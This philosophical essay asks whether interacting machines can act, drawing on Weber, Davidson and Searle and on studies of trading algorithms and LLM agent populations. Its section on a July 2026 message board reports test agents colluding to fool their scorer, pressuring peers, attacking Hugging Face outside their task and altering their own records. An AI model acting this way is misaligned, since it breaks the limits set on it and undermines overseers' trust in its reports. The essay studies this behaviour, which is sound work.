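# Whether machines that respond to each other's behaviour can be said to act

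## The question and the terms it turns on

Philosophers of action and sociological theorists ask whether a machine can act, and artificial intelligence researchers have recently taken up the question too. Machines do things in a loose sense, as when a pump moves water or a trading program sells shares. The dispute is over whether any of this is the machine's own doing, as crossing a road is a person's own doing but tripping on the kerb is not. The question has become harder to ignore now that many machines respond to one another as well as to the people who run them.

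Suppose two delivery robots meet in a hospital corridor too narrow for both to pass at speed. Each robot's scanner detects the other as a moving object, and its software predicts the other's path, detects that the two paths cross, and calculates a new one. One robot slows and moves toward the wall while the other rolls past. Two porters with trolleys would have done much the same, and an onlooker would say without hesitation that the porters acted and that each took account of the other. What, if anything, is missing from the robots' case?

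A century ago the German sociologist Max Weber, in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, used a similar encounter to define the subject matter of sociology. He wrote that a collision between two cyclists may be compared to a natural event, but that their attempts to avoid hitting each other are social action, as are the insults, blows or friendly discussion that may follow. The robots' manoeuvre looks like the cyclists' swerve, but whether it is also an action depends on what makes the swerve one.

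### Behaviour, meaning and the behaviour of others

Everyday verbs are a poor guide, because saying that a robot "gave way" already describes it the way we would describe a considerate driver. *Behaviour* is a more neutral word for anything a system does that an observer can record from outside, whatever the cause. Robots and porters both behave in this sense. *Processing* is turning inputs into outputs by rules or learned patterns. Calling something processing doesn't imply that it has any meaning or purpose for the system. Everyone agrees that the robots process scanner readings into wheel commands. Brains process too, on most views, so the claim against machines is that they do nothing else. *Action* is behaviour that is the doer's own doing, and the dispute is about what more this requires.

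Weber's answer was *subjective meaning*, the meaning that behaviour has for the one who behaves. He counted human behaviour as action to the extent that the person attaches such a meaning to it, whether or not that meaning is correct by some outside standard. Weber gives the example of a man chopping wood. Anyone can see what he is doing, but to understand why, an observer must know whether he is working for a wage, stocking up on firewood for himself, exercising for pleasure or working off a fit of rage. His movements might be the same in all four cases. Refraining from something can also be action, so standing still does not by itself disqualify the robot that waits by the wall.

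*Social action* is action whose subjective meaning takes account of the behaviour of others and is oriented by it. People who all put up umbrellas when a shower starts are responding to the rain rather than to each other, so their action is not social. Someone who accepts money in payment is acting socially, because he expects a large number of strangers to accept it later. The hardest cases involve influence. A person who picks up a useful technique by watching a neighbour has learned a fact about the world, and Weber held that the neighbour's conduct determines what he does causally but not meaningfully. If he copies the neighbour because the technique is fashionable, his action is oriented to other people. Critics of machine action need this distinction. When one robot draws in to the wall because the other approaches, they accept that the approach caused the movement but deny that it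 means anything to the robot.

To mark out the field of sociology, Weber defined action as existing only as the behaviour of individual human beings, which, taken literally, excludes machines. States and business corporations do not act in this sense; they are patterns in what individuals do. In his account, a machine is intelligible only through the human purposes that its production and use serve. He said expressly that he did not intend to impose his usage on anyone else, so his definition does not establish that robots cannot act.

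Weber conceded that the line between meaningful action and mere reaction cannot be drawn exactly in practice. Most everyday conduct comes from habit or impulse, and people are usually only half aware of what it means to them. He also allowed that many animals respond to commands, anger or affection in ways that are in some sense consciously meaningful, though he doubted that anyone had a reliable way to confirm this. A test that required explicit awareness would therefore exclude much of what people do. So an argument against machine action that starts from Weber needs a reason, which he did not supply, to think that meaning is absent from the machine and not just hard to detect.

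### Holding others to a standard

Weber counted both the swerve and the quarrel as social action, but they differ in a way that matters for machines. A cyclist who swerves need only expect the other to come a certain way, while one who shouts an insult must think the other rode badly. The second cyclist has a *normative attitude*, which means he treats conduct, his own or another's, as correct or incorrect, and not merely as usual or unusual.

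If all the robots in the hospital keep to the right because the others do, they are following a *convention*, a regularity that members of a population follow because the others follow it. If one robot then comes down the left, the software of an oncoming robot may register that its prediction failed and plan a new route. So far this is only a response to something unusual. The stray robot would be open to criticism only if there were a *norm*, a standard by which conduct counts as correct or incorrect, and criticising it would require a normative attitude.

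Some philosophers doubt that norms apply to machines at all. Vaesen (2006), in *How Technology Ought To Be Interpreted*, sets out the view of the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who found four elements in any norm: an "ought", the persons to whom it applies, the act it requires of them, and the circumstances in which they must do it. For Raz those persons can only be human agents, because human beings can have reasons to do things and objects cannot. His claim concerns who can be bound by a norm rather than who can hold others to one, but the two questions are connected. If Raz is right, a robot that somehow treated another robot as being at fault would be making a mistake.

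### The standard account in philosophy

Philosophers usually approach action by considering a single agent. Wittgenstein asked what is left if we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that she raises it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* entry describes a scale: a fire is active when it burns a log, ants building a nest act in a sense that the fire does not, and people do some things intentionally, such as knitting a sweater. Most of the literature concerns intentional action.

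The standard conception of action comes from Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson. On their view, a piece of behaviour is an action if it is intentional under some description, and to do something intentionally is, at least typically, to do it for a reason. In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch, turns on the light and unknowingly alerts a burglar. Davidson counted this as one event with three descriptions. The man did not alert the burglar intentionally, but alerting the burglar was still his action, because it was the same event as flipping the switch, which he did intentionally. By this test, however apt its manoeuvre, a robot in the corridor acted only if it meant to do what it did under at least one description, such as "slowing down" or "letting the other robot by".

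Davidson added a theory of acting for a reason. A reason is a desire paired with a belief about how to satisfy it, and the pair must cause the behaviour. For example, Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He may also want a cream soda and believe the barber sells it. That desire and belief would justify the trip equally well, but they were not his reason for going if they did not cause him to go. Later versions of the theory put an intention between the reason and the movement.

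A movement can be caused by a fitting desire and belief and still not be intentional. Davidson himself described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope and knows that loosening his grip would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens, but he does not let go on purpose. Some proposed fixes require the movement to be sensitive to circumstances, as when a climber who let go deliberately would open his hand differently if the rope turned out to be sticky. Robots meet this requirement fairly well, since their controllers correct their path many times a second. It is less clear whether the states that guide them are desires and beliefs at all.

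The standard theory can be read either way on this point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* entry, the theory makes the capacity to act a matter of the right functional organisation, in which certain mental states cause certain movements in the right way. This definition does not mention a biological body. Davidson, however, thought that only human beings have the required mental states. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that for Davidson, believing or doubting anything requires the concepts of truth and falsity, which come only from exchanging meanings through language. This requirement once clearly excluded every machine. It less clearly excludes language-model agents, which are programs in which a large language model chooses successive steps and carries them out with tools. These agents at least produce language, though that does not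 settle whether they grasp the concepts Davidson required.

Another objection to the standard account is that it leaves out the agent. David Velleman pointed out in 1992 that a person can disown the very desire that moves him, such as a spite he does not recognise as his own. In such a case, he argued, the desire, belief and movement occur in the right causal order without the person taking part. Velleman proposed that one motive, the desire to act in accordance with reasons, cannot be disowned and so can play the agent's role. Alfred Mele replied that desires do not deliberate or decide, so no desire could be the agent, and that a person who acts on a disowned motive does take part, though defectively.

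Mele's reply is persuasive for human beings, because there is no doubt that someone is there to take part, but applied to a robot it assumes that someone is there, which is the point in question. Engineers could give the corridor robots a working counterpart of every state on Davidson's list, each causing the next in the proper order, and Velleman's worry about whose doing it was would remain.

The technical definition of "agent" is too broad to settle the question. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whom Tomczyk quotes, define an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. This includes the delivery robots, but also a thermostat. IVADO (2026), a research consortium in Montréal, asked a symposium panel the open question of whether adequate behaviour, observed from outside, is sufficient for agency, or whether attributing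 agency requires access to a system's internal states.

### The case against machine action

Those who hold that machines only process argue that a machine's response to another machine would be no one's doing, because nothing is at stake for the machine that responds.

1. Behaviour is action only if it means something to the one who behaves.
2. Taking part in social life also requires treating conduct as correct or incorrect.
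3. Both of these require that things matter to the doer.
4. Things matter only to a being that feels the condition of its living body.
5. Machines are not such beings.

Therefore machines process and do not act, and they take no part in social life.

Premise 1 turns Weber's definition into a general requirement. The later premises come from writers on biology and embodiment, who understand action as something a living body feels and expresses. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) draws on work by Nasuto and Bishop to argue that hunger, pain and metabolic need give an organism's situation a significance that computation lacks. On this account, the organism has these values because it can perish, whereas a machine's values are assigned by an outside interpreter. Sensors and motors would not change this, according to the paper, because they only convert incoming and outgoing signals. *The human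 biological advantage over AI* (2025) emphasises feeling, arguing that an AI system will never authentically experience pain, fear or love, and so has "no skin in the game". Premise 4 requires both being alive and feeling something, which are different properties.

The argument is valid. Premises 1, 3, 4 and 5 are enough to show that machines do not act, and premise 2 gives a separate reason for the claim about social life. Every premise but the last states a requirement for action or social life, so refuting one of them would remove a reason to deny that machines act, but it would not show that they do.

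Someone who rejects premise 1 holds that behaviour can be action without meaning anything to the doer. One reason to reject it is Daniel Dennett's view that it is right to ascribe beliefs and desires wherever doing so yields successful predictions. The corridor robots might then be acting. Premises 2 to 5 would still exclude them from social life, because they would not hold anyone to any standard.

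If only premise 2 is rejected, mutual adjustment would be enough for social life, as far as this argument goes, and the robots could take part in it. It would be rather strange, though, for them to take part without acting, as the remaining premises imply.

Premise 3 connects the argument's sociological claims to its biological ones. If a system could mean something, or treat conduct as incorrect, without having anything at stake, then premises 4 and 5 might both be true and have no bearing on action. The critic would then have to show directly that machines lack meaning and normative attitudes, without appealing to what they are made of.

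The effect of rejecting premise 4 depends on which half is rejected. Tomczyk argues that an autonomous agent need not itself be alive in the biological sense, though the agents she examines, such as groups and people joined to their tools, all have living parts. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) disputes the link between metabolism and meaning by arguing that a bacterium's world has meaning only in the head of an external observer, just as critics say of a machine's. This puts the bacterium on the machine's level and reserves meaning of one's own for systems able to explain their own behaviour to themselves as the pursuit of goals. Without premise 4, the conclusion is only that machines do not act unless something matters to them. Engineers could then try to build a machine that meets this condition.

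Someone who rejects premise 5 can accept everything the critics hold about action but must maintain that some machine, existing or possible, has a living body whose condition it feels. The conclusion might then be true of delivery robots but not of machines in general. How much support the premise needs depends on how strongly one reads it. It could mean only that no present machine has such a body, which is a fairly modest claim about current engineering. *The human biological advantage over AI* makes the stronger claim that no machine ever could. That claim needs an argument about every machine anyone might build, which inspecting existing machines cannot provide.

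## How machines respond to one another

Existing machines can show how much they do in response to one another, and how much of this an observer can describe without mentioning meaning. The hospital robots only had to pass each other in a corridor, but trading programs and groups of language-model agents compete for position, mislead one another, settle on shared words and assign work.

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, write down a general structure for systems of this kind. Let hᵢ be the internal state of machine i, eᵢ what it observes of its surroundings, and dᵢ what it receives from the other machines. At each step the machine applies its own rule, fᵢ, to arrive at a new state:

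hᵢ(t+1) = fᵢ(eᵢ(t+1), dᵢ(t+1))

A second rule, φ, turns the current states of all n machines into what each of them receives next:

(d₁(t+1), …, dₙ(t+1)) = φ(h₁(t), …, hₙ(t))

Every machine therefore both produces and receives stimuli, whereas in imitation one party demonstrates and the other copies. Neither equation involves meaning, so someone who thinks that machines only process can accept both. The symbols stand for different things in different cases.

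### Orders, queues and decoys

The case with the longest record comes from finance. *How Algorithms Interact* (MacKenzie, 2019) draws on 185 interviews, mainly in Chicago and New York, with exchange staff, regulators, people who write and use trading algorithms, and others. The algorithms it describes are programs running on particular servers, often in the same building as the exchange's computers. They seldom communicate directly and instead interact through the exchange's *order book*, an electronic file of outstanding bids to buy and offers to sell.

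In MacKenzie's example, the highest bids for a share are at $44.99 and the lowest offers are at $45.00. An algorithm sends an offer to sell 50 shares at $45.00. The message travels through about 100 metres of cable to the exchange's matching engine, a program that looks for a bid at the same price. There is none, so the engine adds the offer to the order book, behind an earlier offer of 100 shares at $45.00. The exchange then sends an anonymised notice of the new offer to every firm that subscribes to its datafeed, and each firm's server updates its own copy of the book.

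That notice is all the other algorithms receive from the first one. They use it and thousands like it to try to predict the next price change. The example book contains offers to sell 4,240 shares and bids for only 1,324, so a crude program might predict a fall. Real programs give less weight to orders further from the best price. An offer at the best price might count in full, one a cent away by half, and one two cents away by a quarter. They also track how the book is changing. An algorithm that predicts a fall can respond with an order to sell at $44.99. This matches a waiting bid, so the engine executes it at once and announces the trade, and all the algorithms recalculate. If the price does drop, the seller buys the shares back for less. Other algorithms, called market makers, keep both a bid at $44.99 and an offer at $45.00 in the book and earn a cent a share when both go through.

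Market makers depend on their place in the queue. Most matching engines execute orders at the same price in order of arrival, and an order too far back may never trade. This is one of the main reasons firms pay to put their servers next to the exchange's and why they write programs that save fractions of a second.

The sociologist Erving Goffman, who was also interested in queues, called the domain of face-to-face dealings between people the "interaction order". MacKenzie uses the term for all the effects that trading algorithms have on one another. He acknowledges that the algorithms, as far as anyone knows, have no self-consciousness, and he asks readers to suspend the intuition that Goffman's idea cannot apply to them. Because he defines the term only by effects, it applies whether or not the algorithms act.

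Human and electronic queues also differ in how they are enforced. In Chicago's old trading pits, traders often agreed among themselves on who had bid first, and by informal convention that person deserved the trade. On an electronic exchange, the matching engine enforces the queue, so an algorithm cannot push in and no other algorithm has to object. Where exchanges have offered special types of order that help some algorithms reach the front, people have complained, and MacKenzie notes that human beings, not algorithms, get angry about queue-jumping.

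Algorithms can also exploit others that read the order book. Suppose one places several large offers a few cents above the best price, where it will normally have time to cancel them before anyone buys. Other algorithms count the extra offers, predict that the price will fall, and sell. The first algorithm buys at the lower price, cancels its offers, and sells when the price recovers. Traders call this *spoofing*, and it is now generally illegal.

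None of MacKenzie's interviewees admitted to writing a program that spoofed, but they were keen to discuss defences against spoofing. One had set his firm's algorithms to give a single big order less weight than several small ones of the same total size, because the big one was more likely to be fake. Another interviewee's firm grew suspicious of orders whose size kept increasing. Enlarging an order on that exchange sends it to the back of the queue, which is a strange thing to do unless the trader means to cancel it.

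Christian Borch, another sociologist of markets, writes in The Conversation that trading algorithms form expectations about each other's expectations, and that sociologists regard such mutual anticipation as central to human social life. He also says that the algorithms cannot think or feel. An expectation in Borch's sense can be as simple as the weight a program gives an order based on how likely it is to disappear. Such a weight is a *functional equivalent* of an expectation, meaning a mechanism that affects behaviour as the mental state would, whether or not anything is felt. In the example of the single big order, though, a programmer worked out that such orders were often decoys and set the algorithm to discount them.

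This suggests that the algorithm is just a stand-in for its programmer. MacKenzie agrees that any single trading algorithm can reasonably be seen as the delegate of the people behind it, but he denies that this is true of the algorithms as a group. The usual example is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. According to Borch, interacting algorithms made US markets fall sharply, causing losses of around $1 trillion in four and a half minutes, and no trader or programmer had planned it. But MacKenzie notes that people were still debating the causes six years later, and that even regulators, who can see which account placed each order, have struggled to untangle such episodes. His own evidence is also indirect, and one interviewee warned him that a developer could be sincerely mistaken about what his own algorithm was doing.

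More recently Borch has studied algorithms whose strategies nobody wrote. The University of Copenhagen's notice of his book *Trading Beyond Understanding* (2026), which draws on over a decade of fieldwork and more than 200 interviews, describes firms building machine-learning models that generate their own trading strategies and can be opaque even to their designers. With a hand-written algorithm, a critic can follow Weber and say that the meaning of a trading order lies with the programmer. A learned strategy removes that explanation, because the firm running it still intends to make money, but perhaps no person ever had the particular tactic in mind. It doesn't follow that the machine had it in mind either, and the tactic may not mean anything to anyone.

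### Agreeing on a name

The exchange supplies the queue that trading algorithms use. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models could arrive at a shared rule without being given one.

The experimenters used the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. In the main experiment, a population consisted of 24 agents, all running the same language model. At each step the experimenters paired two agents at random, and each agent chose a "name", a single letter from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if they differed, both lost 50. Each agent's prompt contained the rules and a record of its last five rounds, showing its own choice, its partner's choice, whether they matched and its score. The experimenters instructed each agent to maximise its own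 points, taking its partner's behaviour into account. They did not tell it that it belonged to a population, and they did not reward agreement across the group.

In every population, the agents nevertheless came to use the same letter. With three of the four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, this happened by the fifteenth round of play across the population. Llama 2, the least advanced model, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did agents choosing from 26 letters.

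In a version of the experiment with only two letters, Q and M, Ashery and colleagues found that agents running Llama 3.1 repeated their first choice 99.4% of the time if it had matched their partner's, and switched 97.3% of the time if it had not. Each match therefore makes two agents more likely to choose that letter with their next partners, so a letter that gets slightly ahead tends to stay ahead until it displaces the other.

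All the letters are equally good, so over many runs each should win about equally often, but some won far more often than others. Sometimes the individual agents were already biased. Given the whole alphabet, they overwhelmingly chose A on their first turn, and the population settled on A. In the two-letter game, though, agents with no history chose M 50.8% of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. They began to favour M only at their third interaction, when they chose it 56.3% of the time, because of how they responded to mixed histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, went back to M 84.8% of the time, while an agent with the opposite history went back to Q only 45.1% of the time. Testing these agents one at a time before the game would therefore not have revealed the population's preference.

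Ashery and colleagues then tried to overturn conventions that had already formed. They added agents that always used the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. Similar laboratory experiments with people suggest that about 25% of the group is enough. For the language models, the figure varied from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had started with. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 populations of 48, in which one such agent was enough. Some Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any outside pressure.

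Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, argue that the results look no different from those of models reproducing material about the game from their training data. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that a model can recognise a game and still follow the prompt literally. It adds that the strength and direction of the collective bias vary from model to model, which is hard to explain by memorised text alone. The reply is convincing about the bias, since it is hard to see what text would teach a model to favour M only at its third turn. It is less convincing about the habit of repeating what worked and switching after a failure, which a model could easily have learned from human writing. Wherever the habit came from, the agents applied it to what their partners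 had just done.

The shared letter counts as a convention only if the agents use it because the others do. The committed agents provide a direct test of this, and the other agents pass it, because they changed letter when enough of their partners did. Whether they could treat an odd letter as a mistake, and not just as a loss of points, depends on the difference between a convention and a norm. Critics can also point to the prompt, which asked the model to predict a player's next move as if it were watching the game from outside. The experimenters' software then entered the prediction as the agent's own move.

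### Posting without being changed

In the naming game, each agent's prompt includes what its partners did and states that matching is rewarded. Agents have much less reason to adjust to one another on Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post, comment and vote. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, examined the site's records from its launch in late January 2026 to 8 February, which include 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. Over two million agents had registered, but only 38,830 had written a post.

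On Moltbook, an agent receives other agents' posts and comments, as well as votes on its own posts, and responds with text and votes. Li and colleagues studied whether these exchanges had a lasting effect. They defined AI socialization as a change in an agent's observable behaviour caused by sustained interaction with other agents, beyond any drift that would have occurred anyway. To measure it, they converted each post into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that posts with similar content get similar lists.

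The researchers first looked for drift by comparing the average vector of the first half of each agent's posts with that of the second half, for every agent with at least ten posts. Most agents had moved only a little, and the busiest had moved least. The agents did not share a common direction or generally move toward the centre of the network's discussion.

The next test concerned votes. Li and colleagues took successive batches of posts by the same agent, ten at a time for example, and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. An agent that learns from approval should write its next batch more like the former and less like the latter. Their measure of this, which they call net progress, is

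NP = [dist(next, low) − dist(current, low)] − [dist(next, high) − dist(current, high)]

where "dist" is the distance between the average vectors of two sets of posts. A positive value means that the agent has moved toward what other agents liked. The values clustered around zero, and randomly shuffling the scores among the posts made almost no difference.

Commenting had no more effect than votes. Li and colleagues compared an agent's posts before and after it commented on another agent's post, for instance the 20 on either side, to see whether the later ones were more similar to that post. On average they were not, and the results were much like those for random posts from the same day. No agent stayed influential for long. When the researchers put up 45 posts asking who or what was worth following, 15 drew comments, and only one of those drew valid recommendations.

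Li and colleagues conclude that what an agent writes depends on its underlying model or initial prompt and hardly at all on the other agents it interacts with. The evidence is strong for the period they studied, since several independent tests agree. But that period was under two weeks, and the vote and comment tests only work for agents with a long series of posts. Averages of this kind would also not show a change in how an agent treats one particular other agent.

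The finding is limited evidence about action, because socialization changes a person lastingly, whereas social action in Weber's sense requires only that someone take account of another's behaviour at the time. A person who argues with a stranger on a train acts socially even if their own opinions stay the same. The Moltbook agents did respond to one another, in that they commented on particular posts. Li and colleagues also saw thousands of posts feed into a scheme for minting a joke cryptocurrency, and they take this as a sign that agents coordinate quickly once interaction is tied to an incentive.

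### The message board of July 2026

Agents with a pressing reason to cooperate behaved very differently. In July 2026 the company OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of tens of thousands of agents based on several of its models. It meant to keep them isolated from one another, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that they did not stay isolated. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days to study the records.

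A mistake in the test made some of its tasks impossible. Agents with those tasks looked for ways to cheat, and in doing so found signs of other agents and a way to leave messages for them. On the evening of 8 July one agent posted a request for help. Within a few hours more than 50 agents had joined in, and by 13 July about 1,200 had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. A message from another agent gives a language-model agent more text to work from. The agent continues that text with its own reasoning, and then with a command to one of its tools or a reply.

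At first the agents mostly asked questions and made requests, and later they mostly shared findings. A division of labour also emerged. One agent, which joined about ten hours after the board began, became its main coordinator. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that received work often passed parts of it on. METR sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents came to use words such as HOLD, VETO, owner and STOP to avoid interfering with one another on shared systems, though they still sometimes came into conflict. METR calls these practices norms, but they may have been only conventions.

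Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing the test, because the results would help the others. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to take such risks, sometimes by putting them under considerable pressure.

The agents mainly wanted to fool the program they believed would score their work. On 11 July they began attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly in the hope of learning how the scoring program worked. About 700 took part. Of the 533 that METR counts as active on the board at the time, over 90% quickly joined. In their written reasoning, agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. METR found that they joined anyway because they expected the research to be broadly useful and were generally inclined to help their "peers".

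It is hard to describe what happened here without talking about reasons. The agents' written reasoning often includes something that looks like the desire and belief in Davidson's account. The transcripts alone do not show whether that reasoning caused what followed, as his account requires, or only accompanied it. METR also had to rely on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and in about 7% of them the agents under investigation had altered small parts of the record. There is little doubt about the scale of the coordination, but more about how well it worked. The agents did some things that METR thinks none of them could have done alone, yet by 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

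The July agents influenced one another much more than the agents on Moltbook did, perhaps because they shared a problem that messages on the board could help solve. Hardly anything on Moltbook depended on what another agent had said. The models also differed, so the comparison is loose.

### A sociology of artificial agents

Some researchers think cases like these call for a new branch of sociology. Bülbül (2026), in *From the Physics of Society to a Sociology of Artificial Agents*, starts from Émile Durkheim's idea of a social fact, a collective regularity such as a language or a currency that exists outside any individual and constrains what individuals do. An "artificial social fact" would be a pattern that arises from repeated interaction among artificial agents, cannot be explained by any single agent's behaviour, and then shapes what other agents do. The naming-game conventions fit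 this definition fairly well, but Moltbook seems to have produced few lasting patterns that would. Bülbül warns against reading too much into such patterns, because an agent may produce the words "I trust you" without the intention or experience that a person would have. Ferrarotti and colleagues, who also call for a sociology of machines, argue that language models learn a great deal about social behaviour in training, so studying a group of them means studying both what its members already know and how the situation affects them.

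Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard in *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*. They count a population of agents as a society only if its members pursue their own objectives, live under shared rules, decide for themselves, and interact in large numbers over time. They think no existing system qualifies. In their view, trading algorithms fail because they rigidly carry out strategies that people have written, so the society is made up of the firms that run them. That seems right for the algorithms in most of MacKenzie's interviews, but doubtful for the self-taught systems in Borch's book. The July message board probably comes closer, though it lasted less than a week. Each agent had its own task to pass, which sometimes conflicted with what the group wanted, and the agents made up their own rules as they went along.

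All three proposals are about patterns that an observer can measure. This is a sensible way to do research, but it means that even complete success would not refute the first two premises of the case against machine action, which concern meaning and correctness. The evidence does rule out the simpler view that a machine responding to another machine only relays what some person decided, since nobody chose the letter M or told 700 agents to attack Hugging Face.

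It is still unclear whether the agents expect anything of one another, as people who accept money do in Weber's example. An agent in the naming game offers a letter because its recent partners have used it, and stops offering it when they stop using it. Its record of their choices might amount to an expectation about them, or it might be only the text that determines which letter comes next. The agents would reach agreement in the same number of rounds either way.

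## Whether machines mean anything by what they do

We can't tell from behaviour alone whether the winning letter in the naming game meant anything to the agents, so critics who say it meant nothing need an argument. To exclude machines on grounds of meaning, they must claim both that action requires subjective meaning, as Weber defined it, and that machines have none. Most of the literature defends the second claim.

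### Signals and signs

Klein (2023), in *Maschinenlernen und Menschenhandeln* ("Machine Learning and Human Action"), approaches the question from the philosophy of education. He accepts that machines and people learn in similar ways, by recognising patterns, forming associations and receiving feedback. A child who tries out a new word and gets a nod from an adult is somewhat like an image classifier whose trainers mark its answers. But he argues that machines process signals from an environment, while people interpret signs in a world. Signs often make a social claim on the people who read them, who rely on emotional and social expectations as well as probabilities to interpret them.

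When a pedestrian raises a hand at a crossing, a self-driving car's software detects a shape and adjusts its estimate of how likely the pedestrian is to step out. A human driver may take the gesture as thanks, a request or a rebuke, and may be embarrassed at misreading it.

Calling the hand a signal for the car and a sign for the driver only restates the conclusion that it means something only to the driver. Klein later supports this conclusion by arguing that only beings who feel pleasure and pain, and who can also imitate and tell stories, can interpret actions, because only they can imagine themselves both as the person who acts and as the person who suffers the action. Trading computers make decisions, he writes, but they do not emotionally simulate how other computers would react.

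Klein is surely right that no trading program dreads another's reaction, but trading programs do anticipate one another, as in spoofing and the defences against it. He therefore needs a reason to think that anticipation without emotion is not interpretation. He has a fairly good one for insults and cruelty, since someone who had never been hurt might not grasp what was wrong with them. That reason is much less convincing for an offer to sell 50 shares, which a trader can recognise as a bluff without feeling anything. Because the argument depends on feeling, it also relies on premise 4 and gives no independent reason to deny that machines mean anything.

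Klein also holds that behaviour is action only because people ascribe action to one another, and that they could always ascribe it differently. If so, his point about pleasure and pain limits who can ascribe action, but not what they can ascribe it to. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, he acknowledges that treating human beings as the only responsible actors is a cultural decision. He concludes that machines do not act in a human sense as long as they cannot take part in emotional and evaluative communication, and he leaves open whether they could ever learn to.

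### Borrowed meaning

John Searle's case against machine understanding starts from *intentionality*, philosophers' term for being about something. A belief that it is raining is about the weather. Searle distinguished original intentionality, which beliefs have in their own right, from derived intentionality, which things get from the people who use them. A map is about a city only because people use it to represent the city.

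On this view a computer's states are like the map. Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, gives the example of a washing machine that displays "End", which means something to its owner but nothing to the machine. Even what a computer is computing can depend on how we describe it, because the same switches can count as performing a logical operation or as adding two numbers. Müller also borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with it. A computer merely acts in accordance with rules, much as a vending machine does when it takes coins and delivers a can.

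The comparison with a map suits washing machines better than the agents on the July message board. When one of those agents posted HOLD to keep others off a shared system, machines both wrote the message and responded to it, and no person was using it. The word had its dictionary meaning from English speakers, but English does not determine which system this message was about. Critics can still maintain, without contradiction, that the message meant nothing to any of the machines and was only text that triggered more text. The comparison doesn't establish this, because a map's meaning can always be explained by a person's use of it.

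Searle's own argument for the position is the Chinese Room, published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers Chinese questions by following an English rulebook for matching symbols. He seems fluent to people outside but understands nothing. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. In *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, Müller (2015) points out that the man's ignorance does not show that the whole room, rulebook included, fails to understand. He thinks the argument still leaves the task of explaining how a whole system could understand when the part that handles the symbols does not.

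The *symbol-grounding problem*, as the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad called it, is how symbols can come to mean something to a system that only rearranges them according to their form. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would go from one unknown character to the next forever. An obvious remedy is to give the machine a camera and wheels, so that its symbols connect to things. Müller examines two proposals of this kind and thinks neither succeeds.

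The first comes from Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, who allow the machine abilities of its own but require that it start with no meanings and receive none from outside. Their example is a simple robot that follows a wall because its sensors control its motors. Its internal states correlate with its movements, and a second level of the machine attaches symbols to those states, which Floridi and Taddeo regard as rudimentary meanings. Müller compares the robot to a sunflower, which turns with the light and which Floridi and Taddeo agree has no meanings. The robot's states can be symbols only if they can be used rightly or wrongly, which requires a standard of success and hence a goal. But Floridi and Taddeo reject rival systems because those have built-in goals or a teacher who marks their successes. Giving their robot a goal would therefore break their own conditions, but without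 one its states have no more meaning than the sunflower's.

Luc Steels, who works on robots and language, announced in 2008 that the symbol-grounding problem had been solved. In his experiments, one robot names an object both can see, the other points to the object it associates with the word, and both adjust their vocabularies according to whether the pointing was correct. Müller questions whether this is a success for the robots, since the programmers decided what would count as communicating and set up the robots to achieve it. He also compares the experiments to a model of lactation, which does not produce milk.

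The milk comparison is weaker than it looks, because a model of addition does add, and the dispute is over whether meaning is more like milk or addition. Müller himself allowed in his earlier paper that minds might be a special case, in which modelling a mind produces one. His question about success is harder to answer. Sensors can register how things are, but they don't make one outcome better than another for the machine. Goals alone would not be enough either, since on his account plants have goals but not meanings.

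Müller ends by separating an easy problem from a hard one. The easy problem, which he thinks researchers should work on, is to reproduce the role meaning plays in behaviour. A machine that solved it would have a functional equivalent of meaning. The hard problem is how anything physical comes to mean something at all, and it involves consciousness, because the experience of understanding is part of what we call understanding. A critic who follows Weber will reply that meaning *for the one who behaves* belongs to the hard problem. That may be so, but because of what Weber conceded about habit, the critic can't demand a vivid experience of understanding behind every action.

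### Words and the people who use them

A language model's words may be about things even if the model has no sensors. In the 1970s Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that what a word refers to depends less on what is in the speaker's head than on how the speaker's community uses it. Putnam could not tell an elm from a beech, but when he said "elm" he still referred to elms, because other people could tell them apart. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, 2024) applies this idea to machines. A model that has never seen an elm might be in much the same position as Putnam, since it learned the word from people whose use of it was connected to the trees.

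Whether the reply applies to language models depends on what it takes to belong to a linguistic community. Kripke held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Müller makes a related point, drawing on Putnam's later criticism of his own theory. Any use of the word "gold" has innumerable causes, including jewellers' shops and chemistry textbooks, and only the speaker's desire to refer to the metal singles out the relevant one. If a model has no such intention or desire, the chain that links the word to gold does not extend to the model.

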